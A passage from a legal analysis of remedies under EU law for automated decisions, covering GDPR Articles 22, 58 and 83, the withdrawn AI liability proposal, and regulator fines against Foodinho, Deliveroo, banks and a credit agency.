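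But the proposal would not have solved the main problem with proving causation. The presumption linked the fault to the system's output, whereas human review comes after the output, so the applicant would still have had to show that a reviewer would have reached a different result. A recital also excluded cases in which the AI system only gave advice and a person caused the damage by acting on it. A bank whose employee approved every refusal could have relied on that exclusion.

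The withdrawal therefore deprived claimants of better access to evidence and some help against providers. It left them dependent on national fault rules for losses that neither the GDPR nor the Product Liability Directive covers.

### What can a data protection authority do?

Article 58 of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, to restrict or ban the processing, or to order the controller to comply with a person's request to exercise their rights. The authority could therefore require the bank to have an employee reconsider a particular loan application. This order is the authority's most direct way to help the applicant, and unlike a compensation claim, it does not require proof that the result would change. But the authority cannot award compensation, and the GDPR gives it no express power to annul the termination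 of a courier's contract.

Under Article 83, the GDPR's higher limit for fines (€20 million or 4% of turnover) applies to breaching Article 22 or disobeying the authority's order. The authority must show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently, as the Court held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), but it does not have to identify anyone who suffered damage. Member states decide whether the authority can fine public bodies. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act have their own fines, and the AI Act also lets member states decide whether public bodies can be fined.

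The regulator does not have to punish every breach. In *Land Hessen* (2024), the Court held that a regulator does not have to take corrective measures if they are not needed to remedy the breach and ensure compliance. A person who disagrees with the regulator can take it to court. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a consumer who had applied for a €5,000 loan won such a case. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden required the regulator to make SCHUFA properly explain the consumer's score of 85.96%, but did not require a new decision on the loan.

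### What have regulators done in practice?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has directly penalised missing safeguards for human intervention. In June 2021 it fined the delivery company Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) note in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that the company relied on the contract exception without taking the measures required by Article 22(3). The Garante also ordered Foodinho to change how it used algorithms to manage its riders. A Milan court annulled the decision because it considered the fine excessive, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 2023.

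In July 2021 the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. It found that Deliveroo had not properly explained how its software assigned work to about 8,000 riders or provided adequate safeguards for automated decisions. As in the Foodinho case, its orders concerned the company's practice and did not give individual riders compensation for lost shifts.

The Garante fined Foodinho a second time in November 2024, for €5 million. It had begun investigating after a rider died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence and the company sent an automatic message closing his account. The Garante again found problems with automated decisions and ordered Foodinho to change the messages it sent when it blocked or deactivated accounts. The second decision suggests that the first fine had not been enough to make the company comply.

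German regulators have mainly penalised poor explanations. *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), an announcement by Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked why, the company did not explain the decisions adequately. It then cooperated and improved its procedures, which reduced the fine considerably. The announcement does not mention any order to reconsider the applications. The fine was less than 2.5% of the €20 million that the GDPR allows even for a small company.

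Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 over a similar failure, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision* dates that fine to 31 May 2023. Both regulators penalised the companies for failing to explain the refusals, not for making them without human involvement.

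Austria's authority ruled in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had breached Article 22, after an energy supplier automatically rejected a customer because of a credit assessment. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information. These measures dealt with the customer's own case but did not give the customer an energy contract.

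The Dutch authority's €825 million fine against Uber is far larger than all of these combined. Even if Uber loses its appeal, the drivers would still need to claim reinstatement or compensation themselves.

### Is Article 22 an unenforceable second-class right?

Lazcoz and de Hert write in their abstract that Article 22 has become an "unenforceable second-class right", like its predecessor in the 1995 Data Protection Directive. In the body of the paper, however, they attribute the "second-class" label to Bygrave, who had applied it to the old directive, and argue that regulators can enforce meaningful human intervention under the GDPR.

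Lazcoz and de Hert explain the weakness convincingly. Automation bias rarely shows in a single decision, so an individual right to human intervention does little to ensure that the human's involvement is meaningful. They therefore want controllers to demonstrate meaningful involvement through data protection impact assessments, which organisations must carry out before high-risk processing and update when the risks change. Article 35 of the GDPR can require an assessment even if a human makes the final decision, so an organisation cannot avoid the duty by adding someone to approve the results.

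The claim that Article 22 is unenforceable is now wrong. Since the paper appeared, the Court has ruled in *SCHUFA* that the article contains a prohibition, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has held that Uber's symbolic human involvement was not enough, and several regulators have penalised companies over automated decisions. The first Foodinho fine, which the paper cites in a footnote, was already evidence against so broad a claim.

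"Second-class" still fairly describes the remedies for individuals. The German awards in the cases above were between €1,000 and €3,000, and higher courts may make such claims harder to win. In the cases described here, no regulator ordered a human to reconsider a particular refusal, although Article 58 allows such an order. The loan applicant should therefore expressly ask the regulator to order a new decision as well as impose a fine.
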